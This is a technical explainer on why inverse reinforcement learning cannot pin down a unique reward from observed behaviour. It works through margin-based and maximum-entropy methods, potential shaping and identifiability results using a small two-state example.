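# Non-uniqueness in inverse reinforcement learning: why many rewards explain the same behaviour, and how one is selected

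## The problem: inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function specifies, as a number, what an agent gains or loses at each step. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer instead chooses the reward function, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects a lot of reward. Researchers call the observed agent in IRL the expert, even if it performs the task poorly.

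Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, and observing more of that behaviour does not show which one is correct. Suppose an agent walks from place A to place B. It may like B, it may dislike A and not care about B, or it may have no preference between the two places and enjoy the walk. All three explanations predict the same walk, so someone who watches it a thousand times can predict the next one very well but still cannot tell which explanation is right. A method that returns a single reward must therefore choose it using something other than the behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the various IRL algorithms as different principles for making that choice.

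### Where the problem comes from

The problem of inferring a reward from behaviour is older than the term "inverse reinforcement learning". *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces it to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal controller could recover the coefficients of the quadratic cost it minimises. In the 1970s, economists similarly tried to infer utility functions from observed decisions.

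The machine-learning version dates from Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. He posed the problem as finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its physical environment. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first systematic treatment. They used a set of linear inequalities to characterise all the rewards for which a given behaviour is optimal, and proposed three algorithms for picking one. They called the existence of so many candidates "degeneracy" and offered their rules for removing it as heuristics. Cao and colleagues credit Russell's 1998 paper with first recognising the ambiguity, while Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit the 2000 paper.

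### Why anyone wants the reward

An expert's policy specifies which action it takes, or how often it takes each action, in each situation. Someone who only wants to copy the expert in the same surroundings needs only its policy, so it does little harm that many rewards could explain the behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward.

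Non-uniqueness matters more when the aim is to explain the expert, because the reward is then itself the finding. "The agent likes B" and "the agent enjoys the walk" are different findings, even if both explain the same behaviour. Russell had human and animal behaviour in mind. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives some economic cases. A labour economist wants the utility function behind workers' choices between job offers, and a health researcher wants to know what trade-off between risk and benefit is implicit in physicians' treatment decisions.

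The other reason is transfer, which means using a recovered reward to plan or predict in a different environment from the one where the observer watched the expert. Arora and Doshi report Russell's argument that even a slight change in the environment, such as a little more noise in the effects of actions, can make a policy useless, while the reward still applies. Ng and Russell called the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

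Economists want the same thing, which they call counterfactual prediction. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied so little that past data cannot show directly what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and computed how the same buyers would behave under other rates. On a much larger scale, Google Maps researchers fitted a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

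The argument for transfer holds for the expert's actual reward, but it fails for many other rewards that reproduce the same behaviour.

### States, actions, rewards and features

Inverse reinforcement learning usually models the expert's situation as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, and in each state the expert picks from a set of actions. Transition probabilities P(s′|s, a) give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action. The reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each state-action pair. The expert discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps from now by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ satisfies 0 ≤ γ < 1.

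A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The value function V(s) is the total discounted reward that the expert can expect from state s onwards. It is convenient to have a name for the value of a single action as well:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states. The first term is what the action pays now and the second is what it leads to. Most of the trouble in IRL comes from the fact that behaviour depends on the two together.

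In the simplest version of the problem, the observer knows everything except the reward r. This is less unrealistic than it sounds because, as Cao and colleagues point out, if the expert visits every state repeatedly, the observer can count how often it takes each action there, and these frequencies converge to π(a|s). With enough data, the statistical problem disappears, and the observer is left only with the ambiguity about which reward explains the policy.

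Many methods also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which are measurable properties of a state-action pair, such as a car's speed or its distance from the car in front. Only the weights are then unknown. The reward can be written as r = Fw, where the matrix F has one row for each state-action pair and one column for each feature, and w is the list of weights. Arora and Doshi cite a project in which researchers used IRL to learn an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features, and then used the learned reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

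### Two models of behaviour

Nobody can get from behaviour to reward without assuming how reward produces behaviour. Two assumptions dominate the literature.

An exactly optimal expert takes an action with the highest Q-value in every state. Usually there is only one such action, so the policy is deterministic and does not vary smoothly with the reward. Small changes to the reward typically leave the policy unchanged until, at some threshold, a different action becomes best. The expert's behaviour therefore shows which action is best, but not by how much. A reward of zero everywhere makes all actions tie, so it is consistent with any policy.

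An entropy-regularised expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus in state s is λH, where H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s) is the entropy of the expert's choice (zero if it always does the same thing, largest if all actions are equally likely) and λ is a positive number, the temperature. In each state the expert chooses its probabilities to maximise Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a) + λH. Setting the derivative to zero, with the constraint that the probabilities add up to one, gives

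π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/λ),

with a sum over all the actions a′ in the denominator. The value of the state, bonus included, comes out as V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ). Every action now has some probability, and the ratio of two probabilities reveals the gap between two Q values: λ log(π(a|s)/π(a′|s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′). The observer gets numbers where the exactly optimal expert gave only a ranking. The zero reward also loses its power to fit everything. Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress this contrast, because the standard example of a constant reward that fits any behaviour had left the impression that rewards are never identifiable, that is, never determined by behaviour.

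Rawat and Rust doubt that real agents care about entropy, because they see no clear reason why a person should value randomness in a policy for its own sake. Economists instead assume that each action carries a small private gain or loss that the expert sees and the observer does not. The expert always takes the best action and only looks random to the observer. Kang proves that the two accounts yield identical probabilities if λ is 1 and these gains and losses follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, with mean zero and unit scale. One can therefore use the formula without assuming that people value randomness, but one must then accept the Gumbel distribution, which Rawat and Rust admit is attractive largely for computational reasons.

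### An example with two states

A very small case is enough to show the ambiguity in numbers. There are two states, A and B, and in each of them the expert has two actions, "go to A" and "go to B", which always succeed. (Going to B from B just means staying there.) The discount factor is 0.5. The expert is entropy-regularised with temperature 1, and it receives a reward of 1 for each step that it spends in B. With the state-action pairs in the order (A, to A), (A, to B), (B, to A), (B, to B), the true reward is

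r = (0, 0, 1, 1).

To find the expert's behaviour, notice that both states offer the same two continuations: go to A, worth 0.5 V(A) from here on, or go to B, worth 0.5 V(B). Standing in B differs from standing in A only by the immediate reward of 1. So V(B) − V(A) = 1. (The full solution is V(A) ≈ 1.948 and V(B) ≈ 2.948, but only the difference affects what the expert does.) In either state, then,

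Q(s, to B) − Q(s, to A) = 0.5 × (V(B) − V(A)) = 0.5.

With temperature 1, this gap is the log-odds of going to B, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of going to B to that of going to A. The expert therefore goes to B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.622 from either state, and to A with probability ≈ 0.378.

An exactly optimal expert with the same reward would go to B every time, and would still do so if the reward at B were 0.01 or 100. The entropy-regularised expert's choices reveal more about the size of the reward. If the reward at B were 2, the log-odds would be 1 and the probability 0.731. However, doubling the reward and the temperature together brings the probability back to 0.622, so the observer needs to know the temperature beforehand to infer the reward's size. Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows it, and the same assumption applies in this example.

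### The feasible set

The feasible set contains every reward function consistent with the expert's behaviour under a stated model of how reward produces behaviour. The set depends on that model. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, belongs to a line of work aimed at estimating the whole set without choosing a single reward from it.

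Two notions from linear algebra, rank and null space, describe how large such a set is. Suppose the observer of the two-state expert somehow knows that the reward depends only on the state: x for a step in A and y for a step in B. The argument above then gives V(B) − V(A) = y − x, so the log-odds are 0.5(y − x). The observer sees log-odds of 0.5 in state A and again in state B, which makes two equations:

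y − x = 1  
y − x = 1

There are two unknowns and two equations, but the second equation repeats the first. The rank of a system is the number of independent left-hand sides among its equations, which here is 1. The null space is the set of changes to the unknowns that leave every left-hand side unchanged, or in matrix terms, the set of vectors that the coefficient matrix sends to zero. Here it consists of all changes that add the same number to x and y. For example, subtracting 1 from both values in the true solution, x = 0 and y = 1, gives x = −1 and y = 0, which describes the agent who dislikes A and is neutral about B. If the second equation had been x + y = 1, the rank would have been 2, the null space would have contained only the zero change, and x = 0, y = 1 would have been the only solution. In general, the number of unknowns minus the rank is the number of independent directions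 in which the solution can move without changing any left-hand side.

Adding the same constant to every reward changes no decision in this environment or any other with an infinite horizon, and IRL researchers usually count a reward as identifiable if behaviour determines it up to an additive constant.

The agent who enjoys the walk is another matter. Let the reward depend on the action as well as the state, and consider

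r = (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5),

which pays 0.5 for every choice of "go to B" and nothing for being anywhere. Both states now have the same value, so the gap between the two actions is just the immediate 0.5. The log-odds are 0.5 and the probability is 0.622, exactly as before. (The step from the true reward to this one is a case of potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward for some function Φ of the state.)

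Suppose the effects of the two actions are swapped, so that "go to B" leads to A and "go to A" leads to B. An expert with the true reward still wants to be in B, so after learning of the change it picks "go to A" with probability 0.622. The reward (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5) instead predicts that the agent will keep choosing "go to B" with the same probability, and mostly end up in A, because it rewards the action's label rather than where the action leads. The two rewards predict identical behaviour in the original environment, so no amount of data from there could distinguish them.

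A copied policy would fail in the same way, because the reward that failed after the rewiring is the logarithm of the policy plus a constant. Rawat and Rust note that the logarithm of the observed probabilities is always a reward that reproduces the behaviour of an entropy-regularised expert at temperature 1. In the example, this logarithm is (−0.974, −0.474, −0.974, −0.474), which is the failed reward, (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5), minus 0.974.

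## What a perfectly optimal expert reveals, and choice by margin

Unlike the randomising expert in the two-state example, an exactly optimal expert goes to B every time, so the observer learns only that going to A would have been no better. Ng and Russell began with this case. They assumed that the observer knows the expert's whole policy π and that the reward depends only on the state, then worked out which rewards make π optimal.

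### Ng and Russell's condition

Write R for the list of state rewards. Let P_π be the matrix whose row for state s holds the transition probabilities of the action the expert takes there, and let P_a be the matrix for an agent that takes action a everywhere. The values of the states under π satisfy V = R + γP_πV, which rearranges to

V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because γ is below 1. It equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, so its entry for states s and s′ is the discounted number of visits to s′ that the expert can expect if it starts in s.

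Now let the expert deviate once, taking action a in state s and then going back to π. It collects R(s) either way, so the deviation matters only through the next state, whose expected value is (P_aV)(s) instead of (P_πV)(s). A standard result of dynamic programming is that a policy is optimal exactly when no single deviation of this kind pays. So P_πV must be at least as large as P_aV in every state, and substituting for V gives

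(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

With n states and k actions, this amounts to n(k − 1) linear inequalities in R. Dong and Wang (2024), in *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that the inequalities are all strict if and only if π is the only optimal policy.

In the example, an expert who starts in A spends one step there and then stays in B, which contributes 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 discounted visit. Starting in B, it makes 2 discounted visits to B and none to A. Hence V(A) = R_A + R_B and V(B) = 2R_B. The alternative in both states is to go to A, so both inequalities require V(B) ≥ V(A), which comes down to

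R_B ≥ R_A.

The randomising expert narrowed the state rewards to a line, R_B − R_A = 1. This expert leaves half the plane.

### A cone with useless rewards in it

If two rewards satisfy the condition, so does their sum, and so does any positive multiple of either. The rewards that satisfy it therefore form a convex cone. This cone always contains every constant reward, including zero, because adding a constant changes no decision. In the example, (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, 0.01), (700, 800) and the constant reward (3, 3) all explain the expert's behaviour.

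Under (3, 3), as under the zero reward, every policy is optimal. IRL researchers call such rewards degenerate or trivial.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, describe the same cone geometrically. They represent a policy by the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair. The achievable frequencies form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and total reward is linear in them. The rewards that make the expert optimal are the directions that point outwards from the polytope at the expert's position. Kim and colleagues also require rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1, which rules out the zero reward and arbitrary multiples. These constraints still allow a reward that is the same for every state-action pair, and the paper warns that a solver may return it.

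Sometimes only a constant reward satisfies the optimality condition. Suppose an expert moves back and forth between states A and B forever. In A the condition requires B to be worth at least as much as A, and in B it requires the reverse, so R_A = R_B. The expert may prefer moving to staying, but a reward on states alone cannot express that. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a geometric test. Each inequality has a vector of coefficients, and some reward makes π strictly best exactly when the origin lies outside the convex hull of these vectors, the smallest convex set that contains them. For this expert the two vectors point in opposite directions, so the origin lies between them and no reward makes the policy strictly best.

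### Preferring the widest gap

To avoid degenerate rewards, Ng and Russell preferred a reward under which the expert's choices look clearly right. In each state they took the gap between the expert's action and the next-best one, and they chose R to maximise

Σ_s min_{a ≠ π(s)} [(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R](s) − λ Σ_s |R(s)|,

subject to the optimality condition and to |R(s)| ≤ R_max in every state. (The gap in Q-values is γ times the gap in this formula, which only rescales λ.) The penalty λ favours rewards that are zero in most states. The bound R_max is there because otherwise, when λ is small, doubling the reward would double the objective and there would be no maximum. The whole problem is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly.

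In the example the gap is R_B − R_A in both states. With a bound of 1, the objective is

2(R_B − R_A) − λ(|R_A| + |R_B|).

Raising R_B from 0 to 1 and lowering R_A from 0 to −1 each add 2 − λ to the objective. When λ is below 2, both changes increase the objective, so the answer is (−1, 1). When λ is above 2, both decrease it, so the answer is (0, 0). At exactly 2, every reward with R_A ≤ 0 ≤ R_B ties. The true reward, (0, 1), is among those ties and is not the answer at any other λ. When λ is below 2, the method therefore infers that an expert who likes B and is indifferent to A dislikes A as much as they like B.

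So λ acts as a switch here, and changing it on either side of the threshold has no effect. This is partly because the example has only two states. Adding a constant to R never changes the gaps, so the coefficients of the rewards in the summed gap must add up to zero, and with two states they must be equal and opposite. If three states had coefficients −3, 1 and 2, their rewards would drop to zero one at a time as λ passed 1, 2 and 3, provided the optimality condition did not interfere. The Gradient describes this behaviour, in which the estimated reward becomes simpler as the penalty rises. Even then, each remaining reward would be plus or minus R_max, so its size would reflect the researcher's bound and give no information about the expert.

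The value of λ at which the switch occurs also depends on the environment. If each action in the example succeeded only 90 per cent of the time and otherwise led to the other state, both gaps would shrink to 0.8(R_B − R_A) and the switch would move to λ = 1.6. With λ = 1.8, the programme would return a strong preference for B in the reliable environment and no preference in the unreliable one, even though the expert chose B every time in both.

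### Choosing λ automatically

Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, returned to this programme because it is convex, so a solver finds a global optimum rather than a local one. They point out that most later IRL methods lack this property. Their intended application is neuroscience, where researchers may base further analyses and experiments on an inferred reward and so need to reproduce it.

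They also derive λ_max, the value of λ at and above which the zero reward is optimal. The derivation uses J, the negative of the summed gap. The slope of J at R = 0 is a vector with one entry per state, or a set of such vectors (subgradients) if J has a kink there. Each vector has a largest absolute entry, and λ_max is the smallest of these. In the example, J has a single slope, (2, −2), so λ_max = 2, which matches the direct calculation.

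They advise setting λ just below λ_max, which should give the simplest reward that is not zero. The program finds this value by bisection. It solves the problem at the midpoint of an interval, lowers the upper end to the midpoint if the optimal objective is zero, raises the lower end to it otherwise, and repeats until the interval is narrow. On the two-state example, the search approaches 2 from below and returns (−1, 1), the same reward as at λ = 0.

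The code that Zhu and colleagues print for this search requires rewards to be non-negative, which their main formulation does not. With that restriction, the example yields the true reward, (0, 1), at every λ below 2. The improvement therefore comes from assuming in advance that no state has a negative reward, not from the choice of λ.

They tested the main formulation, with λ set to 2, on a 16 × 16 grid where moves go astray 10 per cent of the time. The cosine similarity between the recovered and true rewards was 0.85, where a random reward would score about 0. The optimal policy under the recovered reward matched the expert's in 94 per cent of states. The constraints make the expert's action optimal in every state but allow other actions to tie with it. Such ties are the most likely cause of the mismatch in the other 6 per cent of states. If so, the recovered reward is locally degenerate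 there.

In Zhu and colleagues' second test, a snake on a 48 × 48 grid chases a single rewarded square that moves whenever the snake reaches it. Over the whole run, the snake's behaviour is as contradictory as the shuttling expert's, and the original programme would tend to return zero. Zhu and colleagues split the trajectory each time the reward moved and imposed the optimality condition only on the states visited within each segment. This located the rewarded square correctly in every segment, although they had specified the split times themselves.

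### From single actions to whole policies

Abbeel and Ng measured the margin between policies instead of between actions. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is w·μ, where w is the vector of weights and μ lists the expected discounted total of each feature under that policy. Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and looks for the w, of Euclidean length at most 1, under which the expert's policy outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then computes the optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the policies found so far, and repeats until the margin falls below a tolerance ε. Finding w is the same problem as finding the widest gap between two groups of points, which support vector machines solve in classification.

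Here the margin instead determines when the algorithm stops. It stops when no admissible weights make the expert outscore every policy on the algorithm's list by more than ε. Some mixture of those policies then has feature totals within ε of the expert's, so it earns within ε of what the expert earns under any admissible weights, including the true ones. The number of expert trajectories sufficient to guarantee this grows with the number of features and does not depend on the number of states.

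The two-state example with the randomising expert shows how little this requires of the reward. Let the features be "in A" and "in B", and let the start be equally likely in either state. An agent that always goes to A collects totals of (1.5, 0.5), one that always goes to B collects (0.5, 1.5), and the expert, who picks B with probability 0.622, collects about (0.878, 1.122). If the algorithm starts with "always A", the best weights are (−0.71, 0.71), and they lead to "always B". The expert now lies between the two policies. Any unequal weights make one of them better than the expert, so the widest margin is zero, and only equal weights, which give a constant reward, attain it. The algorithm then stops and mixes the policies by choosing one at the start and keeping to it, "always B" with probability 0.622 and "always A" otherwise. On average, this mixture earns exactly what the expert earns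 under every state reward, although each run of it settles in one state while the expert keeps moving between the two.

A textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), warns of this outcome when the expert is suboptimal, noting that the weights and the margin may both be zero. Its remedy is maximum margin planning, which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich introduced for robot navigation in *Maximum Margin Planning* (2006). The expert must now beat each alternative policy by a margin that grows with how much the alternative disagrees with the expert, as measured by a loss that the researcher chooses. The expert may also fall short of this margin, and the shortfall is called "slack". The programme minimises ½‖w‖² plus C times the slack, where C is the penalty per unit of slack.

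Suppose the loss adds 1, suitably discounted, for each "go to A". For the same randomising expert, the programme then returns (−1, 1) if C is at least about 1.61, and (−0.62C, 0.62C) if C is lower. Slack therefore gives a sensible answer even though no state reward makes this behaviour strictly optimal. However, doubling the loss would raise the largest attainable answer to (−2, 2), so the strength of the inferred preference again depends on the researcher's settings. For the shuttling expert, the weights are still zero with slack if the start is equally likely in A or B and the loss treats the two states alike, because the problem is then symmetric.

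Ratliff and colleagues showed their method an example path on a satellite image and had it plan a path in a different region. The method kept to roads when the example followed a road, and sought out trees when the example hid among trees. A classifier that predicted the next move directly did much worse than their method on their laser-scan data. These experiments test imitation, and Ratliff and colleagues describe their method as "agnostic about a real underlying MDP or reward function".

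Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) argued in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the margin method has significant drawbacks when no single reward makes the behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives, which they said often happens with imperfect demonstrators. They compared methods on routes taken by Pittsburgh taxi drivers. The margin method's predicted routes shared 75.3 per cent of their distance with the real ones, compared with 78.8 per cent for the paper's own probabilistic model and 72.4 per cent for predicting the fastest route. Soft margins are still used. The version in Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, returns to comparing single actions. The expert's action should beat each alternative by one unit, with a separate slack for each state-action pair.

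### What a margin does for estimation

So far we have assumed that the transition probabilities are known. If the observer has to estimate them from samples, a reward that fits the estimated environment may fail in the real one. A margin can help here, whatever we assume about the expert's psychology. Komanduru and Honorio proposed a form of support vector machine that minimises Σ|R(s)| subject to every gap being at least 1. This constraint excludes zero and constant rewards, whose gaps are 0.

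In the example, the constraint is R_B − R_A ≥ 1, and the smallest possible value of |R_A| + |R_B| is 1. The points (0, 1) and (−1, 0) attain it, as does every point on the line segment between them. All of these equal the true reward up to a constant, but only because the true gap also happens to be 1. If the expert received 100 in B, the solutions would be the same.

Their guarantee depends on β, which measures how clearly the environment allows the expert's policy to stand out. Some reward whose absolute values add up to 1 must make every gap at least β. Suppose that each coefficient in the inequalities is off by at most ε. The estimated gaps under that reward are still at least β − ε, so dividing it by β − ε satisfies the constraints. Because the programme penalises size, its solution R̂ then has a total size of at most 1/(β − ε). This limits the effect of estimation errors, so the true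 gaps under R̂ are at least 1 − ε/(β − ε), which is non-negative whenever ε ≤ β/2.

Turning ε into a number of samples m gives the bound

m ≥ (64/(αβ²)) · (((d − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²)² · log(4nk/δ).

Here d is the largest number of states that any action can lead to from one state, α is a lower bound on the chance of reaching each state in one step from the start, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. For the two-state example, with d = 1, β = 1, α = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 11,800 samples. This is far more than necessary, because actions in this example never fail and one observation of each action in each state would be enough. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the number of samples by 625.

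Komanduru and Honorio summarise the growth as d² log(nk)/β², which treats α as fixed. But the probabilities of reaching n different states in one step sum to at most 1, so α cannot exceed 1/n, and the bound grows at least as fast as n log n. In their follow-up, *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), they found that no method can avoid growth of that order in the worst case.

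### Convention or evidence

Real experts may not have wide margins. Someone who barely prefers B and someone who strongly prefers it both go there every time, so a rule that picks the widest gap assigns a strong preference to both. Komanduru and Honorio describe Ng and Russell's criterion as a choice made to obtain a unique solution.

The chosen reward depends on the shape of the bound as well as on the behaviour. Limiting each reward to between −1 and 1 gave (−1, 1), and limiting the Euclidean length of the weights gave (−0.71, 0.71). Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues require non-negative rewards that add up to 1, and choose the values that maximise the expert's advantage over a poor baseline policy. If the baseline picks actions at random and the start is equally likely in either state, the expert who always goes to B spends 75 per cent of its discounted time there, compared with 50 per cent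 for the baseline. Their rule therefore gives (0, 1) when the reward depends only on the state. They acknowledge that, in general, more than one reward may achieve the maximum.

The usual defence of choosing by margin is that it excludes degenerate rewards whenever a better reward exists. This justifies requiring some margin, but not preferring a larger one when the transition probabilities are known exactly. Any reward with a positive gap in every state makes the expert's policy the only optimal one, and so gives a definite prediction of behaviour. For example, the reward (0, 0.01) excludes rival policies as completely as (−1, 1) does.

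The difference can lead to wrong predictions when the reward is combined with another incentive. Suppose the authorities impose a toll of 1.5 for each step spent in B, in the same units as the reward. The true expert now gets −0.5 in B and 0 in A, so it moves to A. The inferred reward (−1, 1) gives −0.5 in B and −1 in A, so it predicts that the expert will stay in B and pay the toll. If the researcher had set R_max to 0.5 instead of 1, the same method would have correctly predicted the move from the same observed behaviour.

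## What a randomising expert reveals: rewards that differ by potential shaping

An entropy-regularised expert, unlike an exactly optimal one, reveals the gaps between the values of its actions. These gaps rule out most degenerate rewards and, if the observer knows the temperature, fix the reward's scale. Many rewards remain, and Cao and colleagues found a formula for all of them.

### Working back from the policy to the reward

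The value of a state to an entropy-regularised expert is V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/λ), so the denominator of its choice probabilities is exp(V(s)/λ), and π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ). Taking logarithms gives

λ log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Now Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Substituting this and solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′).

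The observer knows everything on the right except V. Every reward that explains the behaviour must have this form, with its own value function in place of V, and any function can serve as that value function.

To see why, pick any function v of the state and define a reward by the same formula, with v instead of V. If v really were the value function for this reward, the Q-value of each action would be λ log π(a|s) + v(s), and the value of the state would be

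λ log Σ π(a|s) exp(v(s)/λ) = v(s),

because the probabilities add up to one. So v is consistent with itself: it satisfies the soft Bellman equation, which links the value of each state to the values of the states that follow. No other function satisfies it for this reward. Suppose two functions did, and the largest difference between them was D. Each state's value depends on later values only after discounting, so the difference could be at most γD in any state. Hence D ≤ γD, and D must be zero. (This is the argument in Kang; Cao and colleagues use Jensen's inequality instead.) The function v is therefore the value function of the new reward, and the policy that goes with it is π.

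With the temperature at 1, the whole feasible set is

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)], for any function v of the state.

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy determines only n(k − 1) of them, because the last probability in each state follows from the others. That leaves n free numbers, one per state. Since the formula is linear in v, the set of rewards that explain the policy is flat, like a line or a plane. It passes through the origin, the zero reward, only if the expert picks every action equally often in every state.

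Cao and colleagues also tried the problem numerically, with 10 states, 5 actions and a randomly generated reward. They gave a standard optimiser the exact policy and ran it from six random starting points. Each run found a reward that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but differed from the true reward.

### The plane of rewards in the two-state example

In the two-state example, the true reward is (0, 0, 1, 1), in the order (A, to A), (A, to B), (B, to A), (B, to B). Choosing a different v means raising the values of the two states by any two numbers, a for state A and b for state B. Each entry of the reward then rises by the change in the state where the step starts, minus half the change in the state where it ends. The feasible set is the plane

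(0.5a, a − 0.5b, 1 − 0.5a + b, 1 + 0.5b).

With a = 0 and b = −1, the rewards are (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5), which describe an agent that enjoys the walk to B and does not care where it is. When a and b are equal, they add the same constant to every reward.

Setting a = 2 and b = 0 gives (1, 2, 0, 1). An agent with this reward gets 1 for each step in A and 1 for each choice of "go to B", so it would rather be in A than in B. Yet it behaves exactly like the expert who likes B. The value of A is now 1.948 + 2 = 3.948, and the value of B is still 2.948. In state A, going to A is worth 1 + 0.5 × 3.948 = 2.974, and going to B is worth 2 + 0.5 × 2.948 = 3.474. In state B, the two actions are worth 1.974 and 2.474. The gap is 0.5 in both states, so the agent goes to B with probability 0.622. We therefore cannot even tell from the behaviour which state the expert prefers.

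### Potential shaping

Subtracting one reward in the feasible set from another cancels the policy term and leaves u(s) − γE[u(s′)], where u is the difference between the two value functions. With Φ = −u, this is the term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) that potential shaping adds to a reward, averaged over the next state.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied this change in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* for a different reason. Designers of reinforcement learning systems often add bonuses to help an agent learn, for example for getting closer to a goal, and some of these bonuses change what the agent does. In the two-state example, suppose that an exactly optimal agent receives a bonus of 2 for each move from A to B. Starting from B, moving back and forth between the states is then worth about 2.67 and staying in B is worth 2, so the agent moves back and forth. A potential of 4 at B and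 0 at A also adds 2 to the move from A to B, but it subtracts 4 from the move back and 2 from each step of staying in B, so the agent stays in B as it did before.

The reason is a cancellation. If an agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the shaping terms add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀).

The shaping terms add up to an amount that depends only on where the agent starts, so shaping changes every policy's total reward by the same amount and does not change how the policies rank. The entropy bonus depends on the policy, not the reward, so the argument also covers a randomising expert.

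Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change other than shaping or multiplying the reward by a positive number can make the agent's policy suboptimal in some environment. But in a single known environment, many other changes leave an exactly optimal expert's behaviour the same. For a randomising expert whose reward depends on the state and action, the formula of Cao and colleagues shows that shaping is the only change that leaves behaviour the same, even in a single environment.

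### What the behaviour does determine

The same cancellation shows which facts about the reward an observer can trust. Over t steps, shaping changes a path's discounted total by γᵗΦ(end) − Φ(start), whatever happens in between. If two paths have the same start, end and length, the difference between their totals is therefore the same for every reward in the feasible set. For example, going from A to B and back has a discounted total 0.5 higher than spending both steps in A, whether the reward is the true one (0.5 against 0) or (1, 2, 0, 1), where the totals are 2 and 1.5.

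Econometricians, who explain apparently random choices by private gains and losses, had an equivalent result almost two decades before Cao and colleagues. Rust showed in 1994 that such choices do not, in general, determine preferences. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, then used a two-period model to work out exactly how much information is missing. If a researcher assumes the discount factor, the distribution of the private gains and losses, and the payoffs of one reference action in both periods, exactly one set of payoffs for the other actions fits the choices. Under different assumptions, a different set fits equally well. The payoff of the reference action is one unknown number per state in each period, which matches the count above. Economists usually remove this freedom by fixing that payoff in advance.

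Magnac and Thesmar also considered the gain from taking another action now and the reference action next, compared with taking the reference action twice. They found that this gain does not depend on the reference action's future payoff. In the example, with "go to A" as the reference action, the gain is the same 0.5.

Their result leaves more ambiguity than the formula of Cao and colleagues in one respect, because it treats the discount factor as unknown. They cite Manski's proof that any model of someone who plans ahead has an equivalent in which the person ignores the future. In the example, an agent with a discount factor of 0 and the reward (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5) also goes to B with probability 0.622. The plane of rewards therefore describes only the ambiguity that remains after the observer has assumed the right discount factor.

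### What maximum entropy settles

Maximum entropy IRL, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues tested on Pittsburgh taxi routes, resolves one kind of ambiguity, though it is sometimes presented as resolving ambiguity in general. The observer records the expert's average total of each feature, and many patterns of behaviour usually have the same totals. The method chooses the most random of these patterns, on the grounds that this assumes the least beyond what the observer recorded.

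In the example, the features are "in A" and "in B". Abbeel and Ng's algorithm returned a mixture of policies with the same feature totals as the expert, although each run of the mixture settles in one state. Maximum entropy rules out this mixture and returns the expert's real behaviour, in which the expert chooses afresh at every step. Up to a constant, the weights that produce this behaviour are the true reward, 0 for A and 1 for B.

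Now suppose a second observer instead records how often the expert chooses "go to A" and "go to B". The totals are about 0.756 and 1.244. The method again returns a fresh choice at every step with probability 0.622, but the weights are now 0 and 0.5, and the reward is that of the agent who enjoys the walk. Both observers applied the same principle and found the same behaviour, but they inferred different rewards because they started with different features.

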